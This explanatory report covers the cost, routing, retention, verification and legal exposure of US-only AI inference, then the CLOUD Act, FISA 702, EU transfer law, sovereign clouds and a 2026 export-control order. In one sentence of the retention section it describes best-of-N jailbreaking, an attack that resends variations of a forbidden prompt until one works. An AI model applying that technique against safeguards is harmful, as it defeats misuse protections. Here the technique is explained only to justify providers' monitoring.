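Suppose the car insurer handles 20,000 claims a month, and each claim file contains 25,000 tokens, the fragments of words that providers count for billing. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives 25,000 tokens as the typical size of a 100-kilobyte page of documentation. For each claim, the adjuster asks for a summary and then one follow-up question. The software sends the whole file both times, and each reply is 1,000 tokens long. Not counting the text of the questions, the monthly total is 40,000 requests, 1 billion tokens of input and 40 million tokens of output.

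Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, 1 billion input tokens cost $2,000 and 40 million output tokens cost $400, for a total of $2,400. US-only inference multiplies every token price by 1.1, which raises the total to $2,640. The same calculation for Anthropic's other current models gives the following:

| Model | Worldwide routing | US-only inference | Difference |
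|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $120 | $132 | $12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2,400 | $2,640 | $240 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4,800 | $5,280 | $480 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 | $10,560 | $960 |

With Sonnet, US-only routing costs 1.2 cents more per claim than worldwide routing. Switching from Sonnet to Opus adds ten times that amount.

The insurer can also offset the surcharge by using Anthropic's cache for the follow-up questions. On Sonnet 5.5, storing a file in the cache for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input, but reading it back costs $0.10. If every follow-up question came within five minutes, the worldwide bill would fall to $1,700 and the US-only bill to $1,870, which is less than the worldwide bill without caching. If adjusters took longer, the insurer would need the one-hour cache, which costs $4 per million tokens to fill. With only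 one follow-up per file, the worldwide bill would then be $2,450, slightly more than without caching.

A Chinese open-weight model on an American host is not necessarily cheaper. Fireworks launched its US-only service with Kimi K3 in July 2026, at a 10% premium according to *US-only Serverless*. By late November the premium was 50% on most models available through the service, though Fireworks waived it for Muse Spark Open. Kimi K3's ordinary price is $3 for input and $15 for output, so the insurer's tokens would cost $3,600 with unrestricted routing. If the 50% premium applies to Kimi K3, the US-only bill would be $5,400, slightly more than for Claude Opus 5.5 with the same restriction. The comparison is approximate because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

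Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all add the same 10% surcharge, which looks more like a market convention than a measured cost. The jump at Fireworks suggests that buyers shouldn't treat the surcharge as fixed, so a company signing a multi-year contract should try to get the rate written into it.

To avoid paying the surcharge on everything, the insurer could send claim files with the field set to "us" and advertising copy with "global". Giving each its own workspace would be safest, because the allowed list would then protect the claims even if a programmer set the field incorrectly.

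### Models, features and spare capacity

Late access to new models is a fairly small problem for customers who choose the United States. OpenAI's American region already offers GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic has set a US-only price even for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with limited availability. Customers who choose smaller markets wait longer. At the end of August 2026, OpenAI offered only GPT-5.2 to ChatGPT customers with inference residency in the United Arab Emirates. By late November, those customers had the GPT-5.6 family, which was still behind the models in the American region.

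Open-weight hosts and cloud platforms can be slower to add models, even in the United States. Fireworks began its US-only service with one model and promised others over the following days and weeks. AWS warns that at least one routing option for Claude Opus 5 may not receive new models, and it advises customers to check before they depend on it.

Customers also lose some features. In ChatGPT workspaces with inference residency, alpha and beta features are unavailable, as are custom versions of ChatGPT built by third parties. Staff can't share their own custom versions with the public. An insurer would hardly miss these features. The gaps in Mistral's regional service matter more, because an insurer that wants to process thousands of old claims overnight can't use Mistral's batch service there.

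The effect on capacity is harder to predict. Anthropic applies the same rate limits, the caps on how much a customer can send in a given period, to US-only and worldwide requests, so choosing "us" doesn't reduce the insurer's official allowance. But the insurer's adjusters work American office hours, when many other American customers are presumably busy too. With worldwide routing, the provider could send some of that work to Europe, where it is already evening. US-only requests can't be moved there during those busy hours. The insurer can avoid part of the problem by preparing first summaries overnight through Anthropic's batch service, which accepts the "us" setting and charges half the usual price.

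US-only inference is also more vulnerable to outages than worldwide routing. A fault at one American data centre need not stop it, since the provider can use another. A fault across the provider's whole American operation could, while customers with worldwide routing might still get answers from machines abroad. In-Region processing on Bedrock is even more vulnerable because it depends on a single Region.

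Software often retries failed requests automatically, and a programmer under pressure to keep the claims system running might set the retry to use "global". Anthropic's allowed list would block that retry. The OpenAI equivalent would be a retry at the ordinary address with a key from a project without a region. The insurer could instead arrange a second American route in advance, such as Claude through Bedrock's US option, called from a US Region. That requires another contract and another set of permissions, and staff have to test the backup before they need it.

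## What a region setting leaves out, and how a customer can check it

Setting inference to "us" controls where the model processes a claim file. Other parts of the request can still go abroad, and copies can stay on a provider's disks for weeks. Providers disclose most of these gaps in their documentation, but across several pages. Checking whether a provider keeps its promises is harder, because the customer cannot see inside the data centre.

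### What can leave the region

Anthropic's US-only switch for the Claude apps doesn't cover stored data or connected services. Storage is a small concern for the insurer's claims software, since Anthropic's API stores data only in the United States, but connected services are a bigger one. If an adjuster asks Claude to find a repair estimate in Google Drive, Google does part of the work under its own contract with the insurer, and that contract may not mention location.

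OpenAI's US region covers both storage and inference, but only for customer content. It excludes what OpenAI calls system data, such as account details, usage statistics, billing records and support requests. An adjuster who reports a fault should therefore not paste the claim into the support ticket.

System data also includes the schema for structured outputs. A programmer who wants every summary in the same form sends a schema, a template that names the fields and sometimes lists their permitted values. A field called "injury type" is harmless, but listing policyholders' names as permitted values puts those names outside the guarantee. Anthropic similarly warns hospitals not to include patient information in schemas, because it caches them separately from messages, with weaker protection.

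OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for any transfer that results from the user's location. An adjuster who opens a claim file on a laptop in Cancún transfers it to Mexico, regardless of the region setting.

Web search queries can also send details of a claim, such as a doctor's name and the claimant's treatment, to other countries. Vercel calls search vendors wherever they operate, even when an administrator has pinned the whole team to one region. Location is less of a problem with Anthropic's code tool because it runs in the region chosen for storage.

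The documentation covers support staff least. Anthropic and OpenAI define their region promises by where the infrastructure is, so an engineer in Dublin can open a log on a server in Ohio without breaking those promises. The car insurer can address this access in its contract if it is concerned, but the Ohio gearbox maker has to, because letting that engineer see the log could be an unlicensed export.

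Subcontractors can also hold text outside the region. OpenAI's arrangement with Cloudflare keeps decryption in the region only for the American and European addresses. Where OpenAI offers storage alone, it may keep temporary copies outside the region, so the Toronto clinic can't assume that every copy of a patient's letter stays in Canada.

Finally, Vercel warns that the text of requests flagged by safety systems can leave the pinned region, because providers handle these requests under their own policies, which Vercel does not control.

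### How long the text stays

Retention may matter more to the insurer than location, because data can't be stolen from a provider that has already deleted it. OpenAI keeps safety logs for up to 30 days by default, while Anthropic says it does not normally retain API conversations, except with its most capable models. An older Anthropic help page, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, described automatic deletion within 30 days. A customer with an older contract should ask Anthropic which rule applies.

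A company that wants a firmer commitment can apply for zero data retention (ZDR). Both providers have to approve it, and both attach exceptions:

| What the insurer does | What Anthropic may keep under ZDR | What OpenAI may keep under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an ordinary request | No prompt or response | No prompt or response |
| Runs a batch overnight | The jobs, for 29 days | Job data, until someone deletes it |
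| Uploads a file for repeated use | The file, until deletion or a set expiry date | The file, until deletion or a set expiry date |
| Lets the model run code | Data from the tool, for up to 30 days | Temporary files, until the session expires |
| Triggers a safety flag | Prompts and responses, for up to 2 years | Images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review |

The overnight batches that would help the insurer avoid busy hours therefore fall outside ZDR. Anthropic's API generally doesn't block such features, so the insurer could have a ZDR agreement and still leave a month of claim files on Anthropic's systems. Hospitals are better protected against this mistake because, under Anthropic's separate arrangement for HIPAA customers, the API returns an error for most features the arrangement doesn't cover.

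Some exceptions are easy to trigger by accident. Recent versions of Anthropic's web search tool run code to filter the results, so ZDR does not cover these versions unless the programmer turns the filtering off.

The Claude app is not eligible either. When adjusters type into Claude Enterprise, Anthropic stores their conversations for as long as the organisation's settings specify, even if no data is retained from the claims software. Companies can also audit their staff's use of Claude through Anthropic's Compliance API. The transcripts it collects from Claude Code sessions on employees' computers are kept for six years by default.

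Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider may still keep some data it derives from the text. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of the automated classifiers that check requests for misuse. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag.

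### Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models

Anthropic requires data retention for Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which it calls Mythos-class models. According to its *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days by default on every platform that offers these models. The rule took effect for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It doesn't cover the Sonnet, Haiku and Opus models the insurer uses, so it would affect the insurer only if the insurer upgraded to Fable.

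A provider may retain prompts because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Each attempt may look harmless, and a provider that deletes each one immediately can't see the series. Anthropic says its staff cannot read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

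Many customers did not accept this. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. In September Anthropic announced an alternative. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, optionally under the customer's encryption key. Anthropic's software still scans the data for misuse, but any flags go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the text.

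OpenAI had announced a similar design two weeks earlier. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests and OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of risk.

Both designs give the customer custody of the stored text, but the provider's software still reads it, so neither is what a lawyer might understand by "zero". Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it is offering eligible customers ordinary ZDR on the Fable models, which it can change or withdraw.

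Terms like these change quickly. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, as quoted by Hacker Neus, AWS told Bedrock customers that retained data would leave AWS's security boundary. Anthropic and AWS now say it stays with AWS. A company that rejected Fable in June for that reason could reconsider it.

### A court order that overrode deletion

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that the deleted chats might contain evidence.

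The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and ordinary API customers. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and it did not affect API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. If an insurer had a standard API contract, OpenAI would have had to keep its claim files, even if the insurer had chosen the American region and had no part in the lawsuit.

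OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and the judge approved the end of the order in October. OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already preserved, under restricted access, for the litigation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, believes the order violated what users expected from "deleted" and "temporary" chats. But OpenAI's terms had always allowed longer retention where the law required it, as Anthropic's do. The insurer can therefore expect any provider to delete text after the stated period only if no court has ordered the provider to keep it.

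### How a gateway chooses a host

A gateway can choose the region as well as the host. Vercel's default region is "global", so two consecutive requests can run in different countries. If the insurer requested a DeepSeek model through a gateway without naming a host, the request could go to an American cloud company, or to DeepSeek itself if the gateway lists DeepSeek as a host.

A team-wide region pin is a safer way to prevent that than a pin on each request, because it limits the regions that every request can use. With the pin set to "us", a request set to Japan or "global" fails, and so does a request for a model that no host can serve in the United States. The pin would cost $4 for the insurer's 40,000 monthly requests.

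Several American companies could still receive claim files in turn under a region pin, because the pin does not fix the host. The programmer also has to restrict the request to named hosts, which Vercel allows through an option called `only`. A pin on a single request can still leave a host without a region, because the programmer can set a different region for each host, and the value `null` sets none for that host.

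The pin also does not control where the gateway receives and decrypts the file, which can happen in any of Vercel's regions. A second setting, regional hosting, keeps this step in the United States or the EU. It was still in beta in September 2026 and costs 5% of the inference bill, or about $132 a month for the insurer on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with US-only inference.

Vercel's ZDR option can change which account a request runs on, as well as which host. If the insurer supplies its own Anthropic key and turns the option on, Vercel bypasses that key unless the insurer has marked it as ZDR-compliant. The request may then run on Vercel's account, under terms Vercel negotiated.

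### Contracts and audit reports

A contract is the weakest of the available checks because it can't detect a breach. If someone discovers one, the customer can claim damages, but these may be small. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees, which on the insurer's US-only Sonnet bill would be $31,680, or 13 cents for each of the 240,000 claim files it sends in a year. An insurer with any bargaining power should ask for a higher liability cap for breaches of confidentiality. It should also ask for the contract to state the region and the retention period, because a provider can edit a help page at any time.

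Each response from Anthropic also reports where inference ran, and each response from Vercel names both the host and the region. These fields are very good for catching the insurer's own mistakes, such as a program that someone forgot to switch to "us". They are much less useful for checking the provider, because the provider writes them itself.

The insurer also can't use response times to tell whether a request went abroad, because the added delay is too small to notice within the time a model takes to answer.

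An audit report gives customers the findings of someone who has examined the company from the inside. OpenAI has ISO certificates for its management of security, privacy and AI, and a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's security controls. A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period of months, so it is the one to ask for.

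Even a good report may leave the insurer's question unanswered. The audited company decides which systems and commitments the report covers, and the accountant tests samples from a period that has already ended. The insurer should look for a specific control, such as one ensuring that requests marked "us" reach only American machines, and see how the accountant tested it. If the report does not cover routing, it is little more than evidence that the company is generally careful.

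### Keys that the customer holds

Customer-held keys give the insurer some control that does not depend on the provider's good behaviour, but only over stored data. OpenAI generates a data key and uses it to encrypt the customer's content. A key service in the customer's own cloud account then encrypts that data key with a master key, and OpenAI needs the same service to decrypt the data key. If the customer disables the master key, the stored text becomes unreadable.

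Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* gives the delay as about an hour. The customer's cloud provider also logs each use of the master key, so the insurer has a record that Anthropic does not write.

The customer's key has no effect during inference, and it does not cover all stored data. According to a fuller June 2026 version of the same guide, Anthropic does not use the key for caches, data that lasts less than 24 hours, or audit logs.

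Customer-managed keys also have drawbacks. Once a customer attaches a key to an Anthropic workspace, it cannot remove or replace the key, and the workspace has to retain data, which rules out ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) there. An insurer that can get ZDR is probably better off having no text stored than having encrypted text stored. Losing the key is also final, since OpenAI cannot recover the data after a permanent revocation and the customer has to start again in a new workspace.

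### Running the model on the company's own machines

If the insurer runs an open-weight model in its own building, it can check the machine's location in person. It can also block all outgoing traffic from the machine, read its own network logs and decide for itself what to delete. No outside provider handles the prompt, so the insurer doesn't need most of the promises in this section.

Running its own machines would be expensive for a firm of the insurer's size. At the reserved rate of $37.56 an hour in Xia and colleagues' paper, renting an eight-GPU machine around the clock costs about $27,400 a month, ten times the insurer's US-only bill for Sonnet. A machine in the insurer's own building would need staff, power and spare parts as well. The insurer would also lose access to closed models such as Claude and GPT. Running its own machines makes sense for a company that can keep them busy,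 or whose data is sensitive enough to justify idle hardware.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing is meant to give a customer similar assurance on somebody else's machine. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operator cannot read. The model still works on readable text, but only inside this area. Remote attestation gives the customer cryptographic proof of what software is running there.

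Details differ between manufacturers, but an exchange works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the chip maker gives each processor a secret from which it derives signing keys, and issues certificates for the matching public keys.
2. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it loads into the protected area. Changing one line of that software changes the fingerprint.
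3. The insurer's software sends a random number, so that the server cannot replay an old answer.
4. The processor signs a report containing the random number, the fingerprint, its firmware version and a public key that the protected software has just created. The GPU signs a report of its own.
5. The insurer's software checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates, rejects outdated firmware, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.
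6. If everything matches, it encrypts the claim file with the new public key. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt it.

*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that joins these steps for Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 GPUs and adds verifiable software logs. The logs are necessary because a fingerprint shows only which program is running, and that program may copy every prompt to disk. Somebody has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint. An insurer would normally rely on outside researchers for this, and would need them again after each update.

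In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that attestation gives "stronger, auditable guarantees than from policy alone", but also lists software updates and incident handling among the difficulties. Apple already uses attestation for its own AI servers, and Microsoft and Google rent out protected machines with H100 chips, on which a company could run an open-weight model. The insurer gets no attestation it can check for an ordinary request to Claude or GPT.

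Even a perfect attestation would not prove that a request stayed in the United States, because the attestation report identifies the chip and its software but not the chip's location. A host can publish a list of which chip is in which building, but the customer has to trust that the list is accurate.

Timing helps a little in checking where a processor is, because it can return a signed report much faster than a model can write an answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a processor that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius around Columbus, Ohio, includes Toronto, so a reply that fast doesn't prove that the processor is in the United States.

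### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the security firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD servers. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and recovered keys that the processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear protected. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because the GPU relies on a protected processor beside it. Weeks earlier, another team had shown that a device costing about $50 could defeat protections on servers with an older type of memory.

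Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access to the memory. Nvidia advised customers to combine the technology with physical security.

The replies are accurate, but they are a large concession, because the host's own technicians have the easiest physical access to a server, and the customer bought the protection partly to avoid having to trust them. The protection still works against an intruder who breaks in over the network, or an administrator who looks at a claim file out of curiosity. It cannot be relied on to stop a determined host, or anyone who can compel the host to open the server room, so the customer still needs to know where the machine is and who guards it.

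In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious host interfere with protected software without touching the hardware. AMD rated it as low severity and released fixes. Because of flaws like this, the customer's firmware check in the fifth step should reject even a genuine chip if its firmware is old.

### What the insurer can verify

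| Promise | Best check available | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Every request asks for US inference | Allowed list, and the region field in each response | Very little |
| The model ran in the United States | Audit report that covers routing | The provider's routing on any given day |
| The gateway used the named host | Host field in each response | The gateway's own report and handling of the text |
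| The provider deleted the text | Contract and audit report | That no copy survives |
| Stored text is unreadable without the insurer's key | Key-service logs, and a trial with the key disabled | Caches, logs, and the text during inference |
| Only approved software reads the prompt | Remote attestation, where a host offers it | Location, physical security, and whoever reviewed the software |

The encryption key is the easiest to test. The insurer can create a trial workspace, store a made-up insurance claim there, disable the key and check about an hour later whether the claim still opens. A customer can't confirm deletion with a similar test, because even if it finds no remaining copy of a file, the provider may still have one.

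With an ordinary API, the insurer has to take the two promises it probably cares about most, American inference and prompt deletion, largely on trust. The insurer has some reason to trust a large provider, which has auditors, many other customers and a reputation to lose. It can also rely less on trust by sending less data. A model can summarise a car accident without the claimant's Social Security number or bank details, and software on the insurer's own machines can remove both before the request leaves.

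## Why the provider's nationality matters as well as the server's location

A provider can keep every promise about location and deletion and still have to hand over a customer's data, because courts have power over companies and people as well as machines. A judge in New York can order an American company to produce a file from its server in Dublin, and an employee in Seattle can usually retrieve it remotely. The company's nationality therefore largely determines which government can order it to hand over data, although the server's location determines which police force can seize the machine.

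### The Microsoft Ireland dispute

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin.

The relevant law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, did not mention foreign servers. Microsoft compared the warrant to a police search, which would take place in Ireland, where the emails were, and American search warrants generally don't apply abroad. It wanted investigators to ask the Irish government for help under a treaty. The US government compared the warrant to a subpoena, which orders a company to bring documents it controls. Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States, so on this view nothing legally relevant would happen in Ireland.

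A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in July 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided it, because Congress changed the law the following month by passing the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). The government obtained a new warrant under the amended law, and in April the Court declared the case moot.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

Under the CLOUD Act, the US government can compel a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The law covers firms that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which reasonably describes AI companies with a public API.

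The power is narrower than its reputation in Europe suggests. Investigators generally need a warrant to read the contents of communications, and a judge must first find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. Under 2017 Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should also approach a business customer before its cloud provider, unless that would compromise the investigation. But a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer about an order, which can keep the customer from contesting it.

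A US court can also apply the law to a foreign provider that does enough business in the United States to come under its jurisdiction. Other countries claim similar powers. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French cloud company OVHcloud to give data stored on servers in France, Britain and Australia to Canadian police, although OVHcloud argued that complying would break French law.

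A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order. The CLOUD Act's procedure for this applies only if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The provider has 14 days to object, and the court then weighs the two countries' interests. If the customer's country has no agreement, the provider can still ask the court to respect foreign law under older principles of international comity. Judges have wide discretion in these cases, and American courts have often ordered companies to produce documents despite foreign secrecy laws.

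### Deleted text, encrypted text and subsidiaries

Deletion is the best defence against a warrant for stored data, because a provider can't disclose a prompt it no longer has. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) is exposed mainly through exceptions to ZDR, such as batch jobs and flagged requests. ZDR helps much less against orders for future communications, because the provider has each prompt in readable form for at least a few seconds. A wiretap order, which is harder to get than an ordinary warrant, can require a company to help capture communications as they happen. How wiretap law applies to a conversation with a model is unsettled.

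Encryption protects stored data if the provider cannot decrypt it, because the provider can then hand over only scrambled text. According to the Justice Department, the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data. Customer-held keys give weaker protection in AI services, because a court could reasonably find that the provider controls the readable text until the customer disables the key. The customer would have to learn of an order to disclose the data in time to disable the key.

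A subsidiary gives less protection than its status as a separate company suggests. Suppose an American provider puts its European data in a wholly owned company in Munich. American courts decide whether the parent controls the data by asking whether it has a legal right to demand the data or, in some courts, whether it could get the data in practice. A parent that can replace the subsidiary's directors will find it hard to show that it lacks control. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne reached much the same conclusion in an opinion for Germany's interior ministry that became public in late 2025.

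The separation offers more protection if only the subsidiary's staff can open the data and local law forbids them to do so for a foreign government. The staff in Munich then could not lawfully follow the parent's instruction to open it. It is hard to predict how an American judge would respond, and the judge could still fine the parent.

### Surveillance under Section 702

Warrants are used to investigate crimes, but American intelligence agencies have a separate power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to collect communications from American providers without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence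 Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret, reviews the rules and can approve surveillance for up to a year. The government then directs providers to assist.

A target must be a non-US person whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. The American car insurer therefore can't be a target, although the agencies may collect its messages to someone who is. They can target a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart if its engineers' communications contain foreign intelligence, for instance about a customer in Iran. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the agencies use this power to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. The law counts remote computing services as providers, so it probably covers companies that run AI models, but the directives are secret.

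Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to agree on a renewal, but the surveillance continues because transition rules keep existing orders and directives in force until they expire. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), by an American privacy group, gives that date as March 2027. A provider can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, but the court can hold the provider in contempt for refusing to obey. A challenge based on the lapse looks weak, since the court ruled in 2008 that directives under an expired predecessor law remained enforceable.

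If Congress does nothing, the agencies will then generally need an individual order for each target and must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would be a real gain for the Stuttgart company, but Congress may still renew the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. Representative Jim Himes, a Democratic supporter of the power, wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) described the same push on 20 November, when Congress had yet to renew the law.

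### European limits on American access

The EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, generally allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it remains protected to roughly the European standard. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that American law fell short, because surveillance under Section 702 went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. The ruling, known as Schrems II, ended Privacy Shield, an arrangement that thousands of companies had used to transfer data to the US.

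Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts if they added safeguards where foreign law made the contracts ineffective. This option was nearly unusable for AI services, because a model has to process prompts as readable text. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considered a cloud provider that needs readable text in a country with excessive surveillance powers. It could not think of any technical measure that would solve the problem.

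The United States responded in October 2022 with an executive order that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and creates a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The European Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework on that basis in July 2023. European companies can now send personal data to American firms that have certified that they comply with the framework, without assessing American surveillance law themselves.

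Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found that the review court was independent enough and that its after-the-fact scrutiny of surveillance was sufficient. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. Such appeals often take well over a year, and the framework stays in force in the meantime.

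The ruling offers limited reassurance because the General Court assessed the framework as it stood in 2023. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one of the US oversight bodies on which the framework relies, and left it without a quorum. The Court of Justice has also struck down both of the framework's predecessors. A European company signing a long contract should ask what its provider would do if the court struck down this one too.

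For non-personal data, such as a machine drawing, the relevant law is the EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. Cloud providers must take measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data where access would conflict with European or national law. They may comply with a foreign order that rests on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, they may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, and lets a court review the provider's objections. When it complies, a provider must disclose as little as it can and warn the customer first, unless a warning would undermine a criminal investigation. It must also publish which country's jurisdiction its infrastructure falls under. An AI API probably counts as a cloud service under the Act.

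The EU Data Act does not bind American judges, so a judge in New York could order a provider to disclose data that the Act forbids it to disclose. The provider would then have to violate either the order or the Act.

In June 2025, French senators asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux replied that he could not guarantee it, but added that it had never happened. Critics of American clouds usually omit the second part of his answer, which matters to a company judging how likely disclosure is but is of little use to a ministry that needs to rule disclosure out.

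### Sovereign clouds

American providers have responded by separating some of their European operations from the rest of the business. Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first data centres in Brandenburg, Germany. German-registered companies run it with staff who live in the EU, and it has its own billing and account systems. AWS says the cloud could keep running if it lost its connection to the rest of the world.

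The staffing rule addresses a weakness of ordinary European cloud regions. Anthony (2026), in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act*, quotes the analyst Amit Eyal Govrin as saying that when Amazon's Frankfurt region fails, the alert may go to an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad. A German customer whose data never leaves Frankfurt may therefore still depend on people elsewhere who have access to the systems.

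Competing offers differ mainly in who owns the operator:

| Offer | Who owns the operator | What remains American |
|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Ownership and technology |
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Ownership and technology, though staff in Europe approve and monitor engineers' access |
| Bleu, in France | Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft's technology |
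| Delos Cloud, in Germany | SAP | Microsoft's technology |
| S3NS, in France | Thales, as controlling owner | Google's technology |

AI companies have begun to use the European-owned operators too. In September 2025 OpenAI and SAP announced a service for the German public sector that would run OpenAI's models on Delos Cloud.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) says its servers give its own staff no technical means of reading what customers are processing. Since 2020, it has also published how many times it has given the US government a business or government customer's content that was stored outside the United States, and it has reported none.

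Critics reply that Amazon still owns the whole operation. Govrin's team graded seven large cloud companies on 40 offerings and found that none had a solution to the CLOUD Act, according to Anthony. SecNumCloud, France's strictest cloud certification, limits any single non-European shareholder to 24% and all of them together to 39%. A wholly owned Amazon subsidiary therefore cannot qualify, however carefully it is staffed. S3NS obtained the certification in December 2025.

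The critics are right about the law, and Amazon's record doesn't refute them, because a court could still make an order even if none has done so before. But the record is good evidence that such an order is unlikely, which may be enough for the Stuttgart company, even if it isn't for a defence ministry.

### Control over supply

European ownership does not protect Bleu or S3NS if their American suppliers stop sending software updates. In this second sense, sovereignty is a customer's ability to keep using a service when a foreign government wants that use to stop. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, and the episode remains disputed. A year later the US government sent a letter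 that cut off access to two AI models.

### The June 2026 export-control order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order about both models from the Commerce Department.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license prior to the export", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Failure to comply carried criminal and civil penalties, but the letter did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off. The requirement also covered re-exports, transfers within a foreign country and deemed exports, which are releases to foreign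 nationals inside the United States and could affect the Ohio gearbox maker. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own employees.

Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because it could not tell which ones were foreign. The order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An account name and an American billing address do not show a user's citizenship. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

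| Date in 2026 | Event | Which customers could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations for Mythos 5 | Fable 5: none. Mythos 5: approved US organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | No immediate change |
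| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Fable 5: users worldwide. Mythos 5: approved organisations, with wider access under discussion |

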